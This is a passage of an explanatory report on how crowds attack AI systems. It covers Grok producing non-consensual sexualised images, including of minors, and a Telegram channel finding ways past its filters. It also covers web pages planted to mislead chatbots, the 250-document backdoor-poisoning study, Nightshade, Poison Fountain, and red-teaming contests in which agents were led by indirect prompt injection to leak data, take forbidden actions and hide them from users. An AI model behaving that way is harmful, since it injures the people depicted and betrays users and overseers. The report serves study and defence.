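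Grok also directed people to other tools. In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a Graphika report on services that undress people in photographs, Patane found X users asking Grok which app had made an altered picture, or which app was best. Grok named services and linked to them. Patane could not tell whether these users wanted to make images or were covertly advertising.

The trend seems to have spread mainly by imitation. None of these accounts identifies a thread that launched it, and the request was so simple that nobody needed instructions. The number of images also suggests that far more people took part than the forums in the earlier cases could have organised. Some people did exchange methods, and 404 Media reported in January 2026 on a Telegram channel where they kept finding ways past Grok's filters to get more explicit material, but most of the requests on X required no such skill.

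It is doubtful that the ordinary requests exploited Grok, since that would mean making it behave against its maker's intent. xAI had built a tool that altered photographs of strangers and had connected it to a site with hundreds of millions of users. People who asked Grok for such images were using a feature that lacked adequate safeguards more than they were defeating a safeguard. X's rules prohibited illegal content but did not stop Grok from making it. People could now learn how to humiliate someone from Grok's public replies, which had also spread its antisemitic posts in July 2025.

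X could test this explanation with its own records, but it has not published such an analysis. If most people made their first request soon after seeing one of Grok's edited pictures, that would confirm that they were imitating what they saw. A sudden rise in requests from accounts that had all followed the same outside link would suggest a raid.

The number of accounts alone does not show how many people are involved. Since April 2025, according to Patane, about 45,000 X accounts have posted more than 74,000 advertisements for one undressing service, using 16 nearly identical formats. The accounts were very likely automated or fake, so a single business may be behind them all.

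### xAI's restrictions

X first held users responsible. At the start of January, its Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. But on 7 January, Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors.

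On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to create pictures through public replies. Subscribers have given X their payment details and have an account to lose, so the change made abuse riskier for the user, as ElevenLabs had done in 2023. But non-subscribers could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in Grok's separate app. Critics also objected that X had turned the abuse into a paid feature.

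On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block the creation of such pictures in countries where they were illegal. Earlier changes had only restricted who could make requests, not what Grok would produce.

xAI's restrictions did not end the problem. In February Reuters described a test in which nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one. The reporters used Grok privately, so their results don't show that the public replies still worked, but they do show that xAI had restricted the most visible route much more effectively than the others.

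In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. Some may have been made before the restrictions, but that makes little difference to the women in them as long as people can still find the images.

### What the regulators did

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so on 11 January. Both restored access within weeks, after X gave assurances. A block is quick and hard to ignore, but it cuts off everyone who was using Grok for other purposes.

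Britain's regulator, Ofcom, chose a slower method, a formal investigation of X. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. Ofcom was still issuing updates on the Grok case in October, nine months after opening it.

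The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. They must do this before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The Commission can therefore examine what X did before it connected the editing tool to the site, as well as how fast it reacted. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

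On 3 December 2026, Vergnolle still saw the investigation as a test the Commission had yet to pass. She asks whether Europe needs more rules for AI or should enforce the ones it has, and argues that a regulator that can't act effectively on sexual images of children has little hope with more contested content. Her point about speed is hard to dispute, since Grok made its millions of images in less than two weeks and the investigation had lasted more than ten months by that December.

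### The EU ban on nudification apps

The newest European rule forbids AI systems that make sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). EU legislators added it to the AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, in an amendment that took effect in July.

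A provider may not offer a system in the EU that is designed to produce such material. This part of the ban targets services that openly advertise undressing. Providers of general image generators must also take reasonable measures to stop people from using them to produce it. A company that breaks one of the AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

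The duty to take reasonable measures matters most for a company like xAI. In January, X had warned users that they would bear the consequences of what they asked Grok to make. Users can still be liable, but the provider is now also responsible for its own safeguards, and it would find it very hard to defend a generator that digitally undresses a stranger in response to a plain request.

It is harder to judge a provider whose generator fails only against a new method from a 4chan challenge, because no filter stops every attempt. It would make sense to judge the provider partly on whether it had tested the generator against known methods and how quickly it blocked a new one once people were sharing it. Regulators and courts have not yet decided how much of this the law requires.

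Specialised undressing services will be difficult to catch, even though the ban clearly covers them. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten web addresses with slightly different spellings, all leading to identical sites. Some of these sites contained code that appeared to show a harmless page to automated checkers and the real one to human visitors. If a regulator shuts down one address, the same service may be running at another the next day.

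The ban also leaves a gap for personal use of downloaded models, which 4chan's users have already turned to. The AI Act's duties for users don't apply to someone acting in a purely personal capacity, so they don't cover a person who makes such an image at home with a downloaded model. Under a separate EU directive, member states must make it a crime by June 2027 to publish sexual deepfakes without consent if doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

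## Communities that plant false material for AI systems to find

Some communities plant false material on the web for AI systems to find. It can reach a chatbot during training, because developers train models on huge numbers of copied web pages. It can also reach a chatbot during a conversation, because many chatbots search the live web while answering, as Ticong (2026) explains in *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

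A page planted for live search can change an answer within a day, but one planted for training has no effect until the developer has collected it, trained a new model on it and released that model, which usually takes months. Learning from users' messages involves a similar delay, and in both cases a group has no quick result to share.

The damage is also easier to undo in live search, because answers stop drawing on a false page once the company excludes it. Excluding the page doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it, just as discarding the user ratings would not have stopped GPT-4o from flattering users once it had learned to.

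### Glorbo

According to Know Your Meme, a Reddit user posted a screenshot on 20 July 2023 of articles that Z League, a gaming company, had apparently generated from threads in Reddit's World of Warcraft forum. Another user, kaefer_kriegerin, then wrote an excited post about Glorbo, a made-up new feature of the game, and stated in it that they wanted "some major bot operated news websites" to write about it.

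Other players joined in, complaining that Glorbo was too powerful and inventing further features called "Klikclac" and "zoop". Z League's blog soon reported that players were eagerly awaiting Glorbo but disagreed about Klikclac. PC Gamer's *WoW players spring trap on hapless AI article generators* notes that the blog article's supposed author had published more than 50 others in a day. Engadget's *Redditors troll an AI content farm into covering a fake 'WoW' feature* points out that the blog article also quoted the sentence about bot-operated websites.

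When people began laughing at the article, Z League added "(Satire)" to the headline and then deleted it. The blog soon ran another story paraphrasing the Reddit comments about Glorbo, according to SlashGear's *AI Just Got Pranked Into A Mistake No Human Would've Fallen For*. It also published a second hoax, about the game taking away players' keys. Several other automated sites also reported Glorbo as real.

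The evidence of coordination is excellent. The post named the kind of target, it came before the article, and people played along in the same thread, so this was an explicit call. A single post might have been enough without the replies. They gave the blog more nonsense to repeat and may have made its software more likely to pick up the thread, but nobody has shown how the software chose its stories.

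In *Fooling an AI Article Writer*, security expert Schneier (2023) predicted that such tricks would become common and that bots would get better at detecting them, leading to an arms race.

### The steakhouse posts

London Reddit users chose a harder target the following year, Google's AI. In October 2024 someone complained on the city's forum that influencers had ruined Black Pig, a sandwich stall in Borough Market, where the queue now exceeded 200 people. In the replies, people began recommending Angus Steakhouse, a chain that Londoners regard as a tourist trap. At least five more threads praised it over the next few days, according to Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google's AI to Keep Tourists Out*.

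One commenter hoped that AI would learn from the thread's "ringing endorsement" and send tourists there. The idea was reasonable because the posts could have reached Google's systems in two ways. Google's AI summaries drew on Reddit pages, and in February 2024 Google had agreed to pay Reddit $60 million for the right to train on its content.

The forum's moderators seem to have enjoyed the joke. *Angus Steakhouse controversy proves that we can’t sleepwalk into a world* (Coffey, 2024) quotes a mock-solemn notice saying that a post reported as spam would stay up because it broke no rules.

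These users shared a target and some stated the aim, but the reports include no quoted instructions, and most people were probably just copying a joke from others.

There is no good evidence that the posts worked. On 28 October, Android Authority's *Redditors game Google AI to keep favorite food spots influencer-free* (2024) said any effect remained to be seen. Neither Gizmodo nor Coffey compared Google's recommendations before and after the posts. Counting customers would not show whether the posts worked because, as Coffey points out, tourists already ate there.

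The group also faced a lot of competing material. People had been reviewing Angus Steakhouse for decades, often harshly, whereas nobody had written about Glorbo before July 2023. Within days, news articles were also explaining the joke, and a system searching the web could find them as easily as the posts.

### One journalist and one web page

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, changed chatbots' answers while working alone. He published an article on his own website ranking technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, and put himself first with 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota contest that never took place. He told Scientific American (*The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*) that within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim as fact.

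Google's chatbot Gemini copied the page almost word for word, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, though it may just have been slower to find the page. Gizmodo noted that almost nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could easily dominate the subject.

A second reporter's failure supports this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that listed herself first, but the chatbot she tested still named Germain. By then the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim, if only to say it was false, and Germain thought this had given his version more weight in search results. Fortune (2024) had described a similar effect after Google's AI recommended putting glue on pizza. Journalists who mocked the advice gave Google more material to repeat it from.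 Fortune compared this to "Googlebombing", an older prank in which many websites link the same phrase to one page to raise it in search results.

Someone who saw only the chatbots' answers could have mistaken Germain's claim for the work of an organised group. He was imitating companies that do the same thing for money. He cited a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, drew on a company's ranking of itself as number one. Other examples concerned health and personal finance, where a false answer can do real harm. One cannabis brand got AI to say that its gummies were "free from side effects".

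### Why rare subjects are easier to influence

Three years before the BBC test, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a theory that helps explain the difference between Glorbo and the steakhouse, although they were writing about training. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* examines how large a group must be to control what a platform's algorithm learns. The researchers were thinking of workers, such as freelancers whose CVs an algorithm sorts, and did not regard such groups as attackers.

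Members of the group agree on a signal, for example an unusual word, and add it to their own data together with the label they want the algorithm to learn. They succeed if the algorithm later gives that label to anything containing the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023) states a simple version of the main result:

S ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

Here S is the chance of success, α is the group's share of the data, and ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data. A good algorithm responds to the signal based on the examples that contain it. If outsiders almost never use the signal, nearly all of those examples come from the group, however small the group is.

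The table shows the success that the formula guarantees.

| Group's share of the data | Signal in 0.01% of other data | Signal in 0.1% | Signal in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | No guarantee |
| 1% | 99% | 90% | 1% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 99% | 91% |

A group that supplies one item in a thousand can almost control the meaning of a very rare word but may have no influence on a common one. The formula doesn't apply directly to live search, which also ranks pages by reputation, but competing material seems to matter about as much there.

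Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs from a freelance platform. They trained a language model more than 2,000 times to tag each CV with any of ten computing skills. For nearly perfect success, group members needed to alter fewer than 100 CVs if they could change both the text and the tags, and a few hundred if they could change only the text. Where they put the added word hardly mattered, as long as nobody else used that word.

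According to the paper, individuals acting alone are "largely powerless" against such a system. That makes sense on a platform where each person has one CV. But on the open web, one person can publish a hundred pages, and the formula counts items of data rather than people. Fake accounts cause the same problem for chatbots that learn from ratings.

Researchers have since extended the theory. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that adding one song to randomly chosen playlists increased how often an industry-scale model recommended it. The experiment simulated the listeners' cooperation and left the app for organising real listeners to future work. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several groups acting on one system, where the outcome also depends on how closely their aims align. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning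 Platforms* suggests that larger platforms may be more vulnerable than smaller ones.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published evidence that large language models have a similar weakness. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison because they are trained on more text.

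Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Larger models were generally trained on more text. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

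The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a hidden fault that would make a poisoned model produce gibberish when a prompt included the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and measured how much less predictable the trigger made its text. They counted a rise of more than 50 on their scale as a success.

The attack needed more than 100 documents. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Making up 0.1% of the largest model's text would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

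The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers taught an existing model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and when they trained a finished chatbot to answer harmful requests only if a trigger was present. In the chatbot test, this held even after they increased the harmless training data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments do not show that 250 web pages can corrupt a leading chatbot. The largest model in the main experiment was small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish fault survives the later training that turns a raw model into a helpful assistant, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching fault.

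The fault was also very narrow, since the model produced nonsense only when someone typed the trigger. Making a model give false answers to ordinary questions is a different task, because the planted text has to compete with all the accurate text on the subject in the training data. The researchers leave open whether more complex behaviour would require more documents.

AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment closer to that broader harm, in which researchers replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular training dataset with medical misinformation. The resulting models made more harmful medical errors but scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be about 1,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the share of false text matters here rather than the number of documents, an attacker would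 need many more for a larger model. Even so, a forum, or one person with a text generator, could produce 1,500 documents.

### Nightshade

Some people plant misleading material to protest against AI companies' use of their work. Artists can ask web crawlers not to collect their pictures for training, but a crawler can ignore the request. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), from the University of Chicago, presents a tool for artists meant to make unauthorised collection risky.

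The tool changes a picture so slightly that people see no difference, but an image generator learns the wrong thing from it. If a model trains on enough pictures of cars that have been altered to resemble cows to it, it will start drawing cows when someone asks for a car. In the researchers' tests on SDXL, then the newest version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, this attack was likely to succeed with only 50 pictures.

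Rarity matters here too. One dataset widely used to train image generators contained 600 million pictures, but more than 92% of its subjects each appeared in less than 0.04% of them. Ordinary pictures of the same subject also differ greatly from one another, while Nightshade's are designed to push the model in one direction. An attack that only gave pictures the wrong captions needed 500 to 1,000 of them and was easy to detect.

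The damage spread to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon". When the researchers combined 250 attacks on different subjects, SDXL could no longer produce meaningful images of anything. Artists could therefore do serious damage together without agreeing on a single target, although each attack would still need enough pictures of its own.

These were laboratory results on models that developers have since replaced. The researchers put the altered pictures into the training data themselves, so the tests don't show how many would get through a company's own selection. An artist also can't update a picture that a company has already copied, while the company can keep improving its detection. Nightshade may still work as a deterrent if checking for altered pictures costs a company more than paying for clean ones.

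### Poison Fountain

Nightshade is meant to protect artists' work, but Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, is meant to damage AI models in general. According to Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026), the project asks website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information prepared for AI companies' crawlers to collect.

The Poison Fountain project's statement of purpose cites Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who has warned of the technology's dangers. In the forum thread *Poison Fountain*, one commenter suggested that the project might work like copy protection, with companies that paid for data getting genuine data. Another replied that the project's website reads more like a declaration that AI is a threat. A third hoped that making AI worse for a while would allow time for "a real action".

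Futurism repeated a claim that the project's members work for major US AI companies. The claim comes from one anonymous source, whom The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* describes as an employee of a major company. The source also said the 250-document experiment inspired the project.

If so, the members may have concluded too much from it. The poisoned models in that experiment worked normally whenever the trigger was absent, and the attack depended on repeating one consistent pattern. A large collection of assorted errors has no such pattern, and the study doesn't show that a small number of such errors would make a model worse overall. The medical experiment supports the project more, but its false material focused on one subject.

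None of these reports identifies a model that Poison Fountain has damaged. They appeared within days or weeks of its launch, too early for much of the material to have reached a released model. They also give no count of participating websites. The published appeal is good evidence that people were explicitly asked to take part, but it doesn't show that many did.

The project is also hard to hide from AI companies, because it has to publicise its pages to recruit website owners. The companies could exclude those pages, and perhaps the sites that link to them.

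### How much filtering can remove

Developers say they remove much of this material before it does harm. In April 2026 Google told The Tyee, for the article *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (2026), that it had "robust protections against common forms of manipulation" and long experience with people trying to cheat its search engine for money. It said it had already acted against both pages stuffed with search terms and poor-quality lists that promote particular brands.

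In May Google changed its definition of spam to include attempts to manipulate AI answers, though it said this only clarified rules it already enforced. A site that breaks these rules can rank lower in search results or disappear from them, as Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* explains. That is a serious threat to a business that depends on search traffic but matters much less to someone who posts a joke on Reddit. Google would also lose a great deal of useful material if it penalised all of Reddit.

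The hot-dog test only weakly supports Google's claim. When Gizmodo checked, Google no longer named Germain, and ChatGPT called the story fake, but by then both companies had read about it in the news. Germain had also made up a ranking of traffic police by hula-hoop skill, and Google's AI repeated it to Scientific American's interviewer after the BBC had published his story. The companies seem to have corrected one false answer without fixing the weakness that produced it.

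Developers have more time to filter training data. Souly and colleagues argue that this gives developers an advantage, because an attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model. Filters can probably catch crude material such as long passages of gibberish. A false medical claim in good prose is much harder to tell from ordinary text, and the usual tests missed the effects of such claims in the experiment AIhub describes.

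Filtering also depends on good sources being available. McKay and Spina (2026) warn that many websites have lost visitors to AI summaries and now block AI crawlers. If reliable publishers withdraw while forums and advertisers stay, planted material will make up a larger share of what crawlers can reach, even if nobody plants more.

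## Crowds invited to attack

In the earlier cases, companies mostly learned of an attack from screenshots and press reports, after the harm had begun. Since 2023, companies and governments have also recruited their own crowds to attack AI systems, hoping to find failures before they cause harm. The participants do much the same things as members of a jailbreaking forum, but an organiser chooses the target, decides what counts as success and records every attempt.

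Such records could settle most of the questions about coordination that nobody outside Microsoft can answer about Tay. Each event starts with a published call to attack, which puts it at the most organised of the four levels of coordination. However, the participants may not help one another at all, because a prize for the first success gives each of them a reason to keep a promising method secret.

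### DEF CON 31 and HackAPrompt, 2023

The first big public event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised it with White House support. Eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, supplied language models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Mislove (2023) wrote in *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the government backed the event because the country had to manage AI's risks before it could enjoy the benefits.

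Most of the 2,244 participants were visitors to the convention, though SeedAI flew in 220 students from 18 states. Each participant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, or less than two and a half minutes per task on average for anyone who tried them all. Winners received a graphics card. *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data* reports 164,208 messages in 17,469 conversations, or about eight conversations per person.

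The tasks concerned false information, privacy and harm to society, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). CyberScoop concluded that the event had exposed wide gaps in the models' safeguards and that building an AI red-teaming industry would not be easy. The organisers published a fuller report in 2024.

HackAPrompt, an online contest held the same year, had a much simpler test of success. The organisers gave a language model an ordinary task, such as writing a story, and contestants tried to make it produce a particular phrase instead. More than 2,800 people submitted over 600,000 prompts to compete for prizes, according to *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), whose authors include some of the winners.

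A computer can check for a phrase instantly, and nobody can dispute the result. But the phrase is harmless, so the contest showed that users could override a model's instructions, not that the model would help anyone do something dangerous. The DEF CON tasks were closer to real harm but harder to judge, because people can disagree about whether a reply is misleading or invades someone's privacy. Developers have since replaced the models in both contests, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

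### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025

Anthropic chose a narrower and more serious target. Its Constitutional Classifiers, one for requests and one for replies, are meant to stop universal jailbreaks. To train them, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which allowed recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. It then used its Claude model to generate many examples of both kinds, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks.

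Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests by outsiders. In the first, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions, and nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

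Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers and tested it with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of users' ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed by 23.7%.

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack this version. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Another copy of Claude judged whether each answer shared enough detail with one from a model without safeguards. Under the grading instructions in the accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an answer must also cover a minimum number of listed topics, and the judge looks for technical depth and concrete steps, so a vague answer would not pass.

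The judge mistakenly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question, presumably because it also classified the material as dangerous. Most affected participants submitted again. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. The same number of people passed the first question, so the participant count probably leaves out everyone who tried it and failed.

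By Anthropic's account, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One, a two-person team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Another entrant's jailbreak was a borderline case because it needed changes for some questions and, for the last one, parts of the answer. The other two used different jailbreaks for different questions, according to *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies and handled the prizes.

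### The dispute with Pliny

On the first day of the test, someone at the news site TestingCatalog posted that they had already passed all eight levels (TestingCatalog, *Claude AI's new safeguard*, 2025). According to Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of a podcast interview, Pliny the Liberator encountered a fault in the test's interface and afterwards called on Anthropic to publish the data it had collected.

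If the fault let people move to the next question without a valid answer, someone could have honestly reported success on a day when Anthropic recorded none. Anthropic's post on the results discusses the judge's errors but not the interface. Only Anthropic could settle the matter, by checking its logs to see which answers the judge had accepted.

Pay was a problem too. Anthropic offered no money when the test opened. On the third day it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000, including $25,000 for the two successful entrants who had not won either prize. That is about $15 an hour over 3,700 hours, but more than 98% of the participants got nothing. All the successes came after the announcement, perhaps because the money drew more effort or because people needed more than five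 days.

Pliny argued for open publication because AI security needs the whole community to work together. HackAPrompt's organisers had collected their prompts as a resource for research, and unpaid contributors can reasonably ask that others benefit from their work. But HackAPrompt's prompts produced a harmless phrase, while Anthropic's collection included at least one way to get detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic published totals, the winners' names and a general description of the successful methods. It could have shared more without publishing everything, for example by giving the full data to government testers, as the organisers of a later contest did.

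### What the successful attempts showed

The test showed that this system had a universal jailbreak and that a public crowd could find one within a week. It didn't show that the winners could have made a weapon, because the judge compared one model's text with another's and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

Anthropic notes that the test was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from the judge whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set them off and block new methods after seeing them.

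In another respect the test was harder than a real attack, because a participant had to get answers to all eight questions, while a real attacker might need only one or two. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, criticized the earlier ten-question bounty for this, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. A real attacker also has more than a week. The best reading of the results is that the classifiers made finding a universal jailbreak much more work, which is roughly what Anthropic claimed.

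Anthropic continued to test this way. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026), HackerOne supported the human red-teaming of the next version of the system, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested it. Anthropic later ran a HackerOne programme for Fable 5.

### Contests on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can act as well as talk, for example by reading email, running code or buying things. A successful attack on one can therefore do damage without a person having to follow the AI's instructions. The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute held a large contest to attack AI agents from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results.

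Contestants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings, without knowing which model was which. Some of the models had not yet been released. In one setting, an agent with access to 100 patients' medical records had to keep them private, and the contestant tried to get another patient's details. In another, an agent sold insulin under a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and the contestant tried to talk it into charging $350.

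An automated judge gave quick decisions, and contestants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes. The UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind funded the $171,800 prize pool, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Contestants could win prizes for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being the first to break a model.

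Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly. The table gives success rates per session, which are higher than the per-attempt rate of about 3.4% because a session could include several attempts. In a direct attack, the contestant talked to the agent. In an indirect attack, the contestant hid instructions in material that the agent would read.

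| What the attacker obtained | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| A forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adoption of a harmful goal | 7.0% | Not tested |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. This makes planted web pages a serious risk, because an agent may act on what it reads rather than only repeat a false claim about hot dogs.

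Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With ten tries per task, most models broke their rules on nearly every task. Attacks that beat the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones. More capable models were not reliably safer. The organisers kept the resulting ranking private so that developers could not train their models to resist just these attacks.

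### Later contests

Gray Swan held a follow-up contest on indirect attacks in late 2025, with a prize pool of $40,000. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

This contest had a stricter definition of success, requiring the agent to carry out the harmful action and hide it from the user. In one scenario, the agent marked an email about an important contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. For most tasks, one program checked what the agent had done, and an AI judge then scored whether its final reply revealed the action. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit for attacks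 of this kind because contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't do.

The organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The British and American institutes received all the attacks. The public got only 95 attacks on Qwen, a downloadable model, and none of these worked on any of the closed models. This was a sensible compromise, but independent researchers have to ask Gray Swan to run the full test for them.

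Gray Swan's Hazard Hunt, held from 16 to 27 November, appears to be the largest contest of 2026 by number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 157,308 attempts against 26 models succeeded, or 2.8% of the total. The success rate was 0.3% against the most resistant model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, and 11.4% against the least resistant, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

| Event | Participants | Attempts | Attempts per person |
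|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, August 2023 | 2,244 | 164,208 | 73 |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | Over 600,000 | About 210 |
| Constitutional Classifiers, February 2025 | 339 | Over 300,000 | About 890 |
| Contest on AI agents, March–April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 |
| Hazard Hunt, November 2026 | 4,508 | 5.7 million | About 1,260 |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the organisers counted slightly different things, such as messages or prompts. But participants clearly went from trying a chatbot for less than an hour to working at it for days.

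Another Gray Swan contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, began in October 2026 and offered more money, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Kahn also describes Gray Swan's private contests, where developers sometimes provide models without safeguards. Entrants to these contests must be vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements. As a result, fewer people test the more dangerous models, and the public learns less about the results.

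### Objections to public contests

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed how companies and researchers used the term "red-teaming" and found its meaning still unclear. They accept that red-teaming can help, but say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

One reason for doubt is that a contest rewards what its organiser can count. At DEF CON 31, the 50-minute limit favoured quick tricks. Gray Swan awarded prizes for the number of successes, which gave contestants a reason to reuse one good attack wherever it would work. Zou and colleagues found groups of nearly identical attacks that succeeded on at least five different tasks. Reusing attacks helps find universal weaknesses but reveals less about unusual ones.

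DEF CON's second AI red-teaming event, in 2024, was "less flashy and more procedural" than the first, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024). Participants practised reporting flaws in one model with a shared set of testing tools, instead of looking for single prompts that would draw embarrassing output from several models. This answers much of the criticism, but careful reports are less fun to write and make worse headlines, so organisers may find it harder to attract a crowd.

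*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects more broadly that the field focuses too narrowly on technical faults in models. The undressing of women on X is an example of what this focus can miss. People competing to break Grok's filters might never have asked whether an image editor should be connected to a public site at all.

### Who takes part

Visitors to a hacker convention are not typical chatbot users. The 220 students SeedAI brought to DEF CON 31 broadened the group, but they made up less than a tenth of it. Later contests depended even more on a skilled minority. Dziemian and colleagues say that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. In Hazard Hunt, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, made a successful attack.

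How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. An organiser who wants to know whether a determined attacker can get through needs skilled people, but doesn't need a representative sample. If the question is whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to the elderly, or insults people in a language its makers don't speak, then elderly people and speakers of that language need to take part. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and helped organise DEF CON 31, told CyberScoop that the aim was to study how the technology interacts with "human beings and humanity". Volunteers at a hacker convention are better suited to testing whether an attacker can get through than to that aim.

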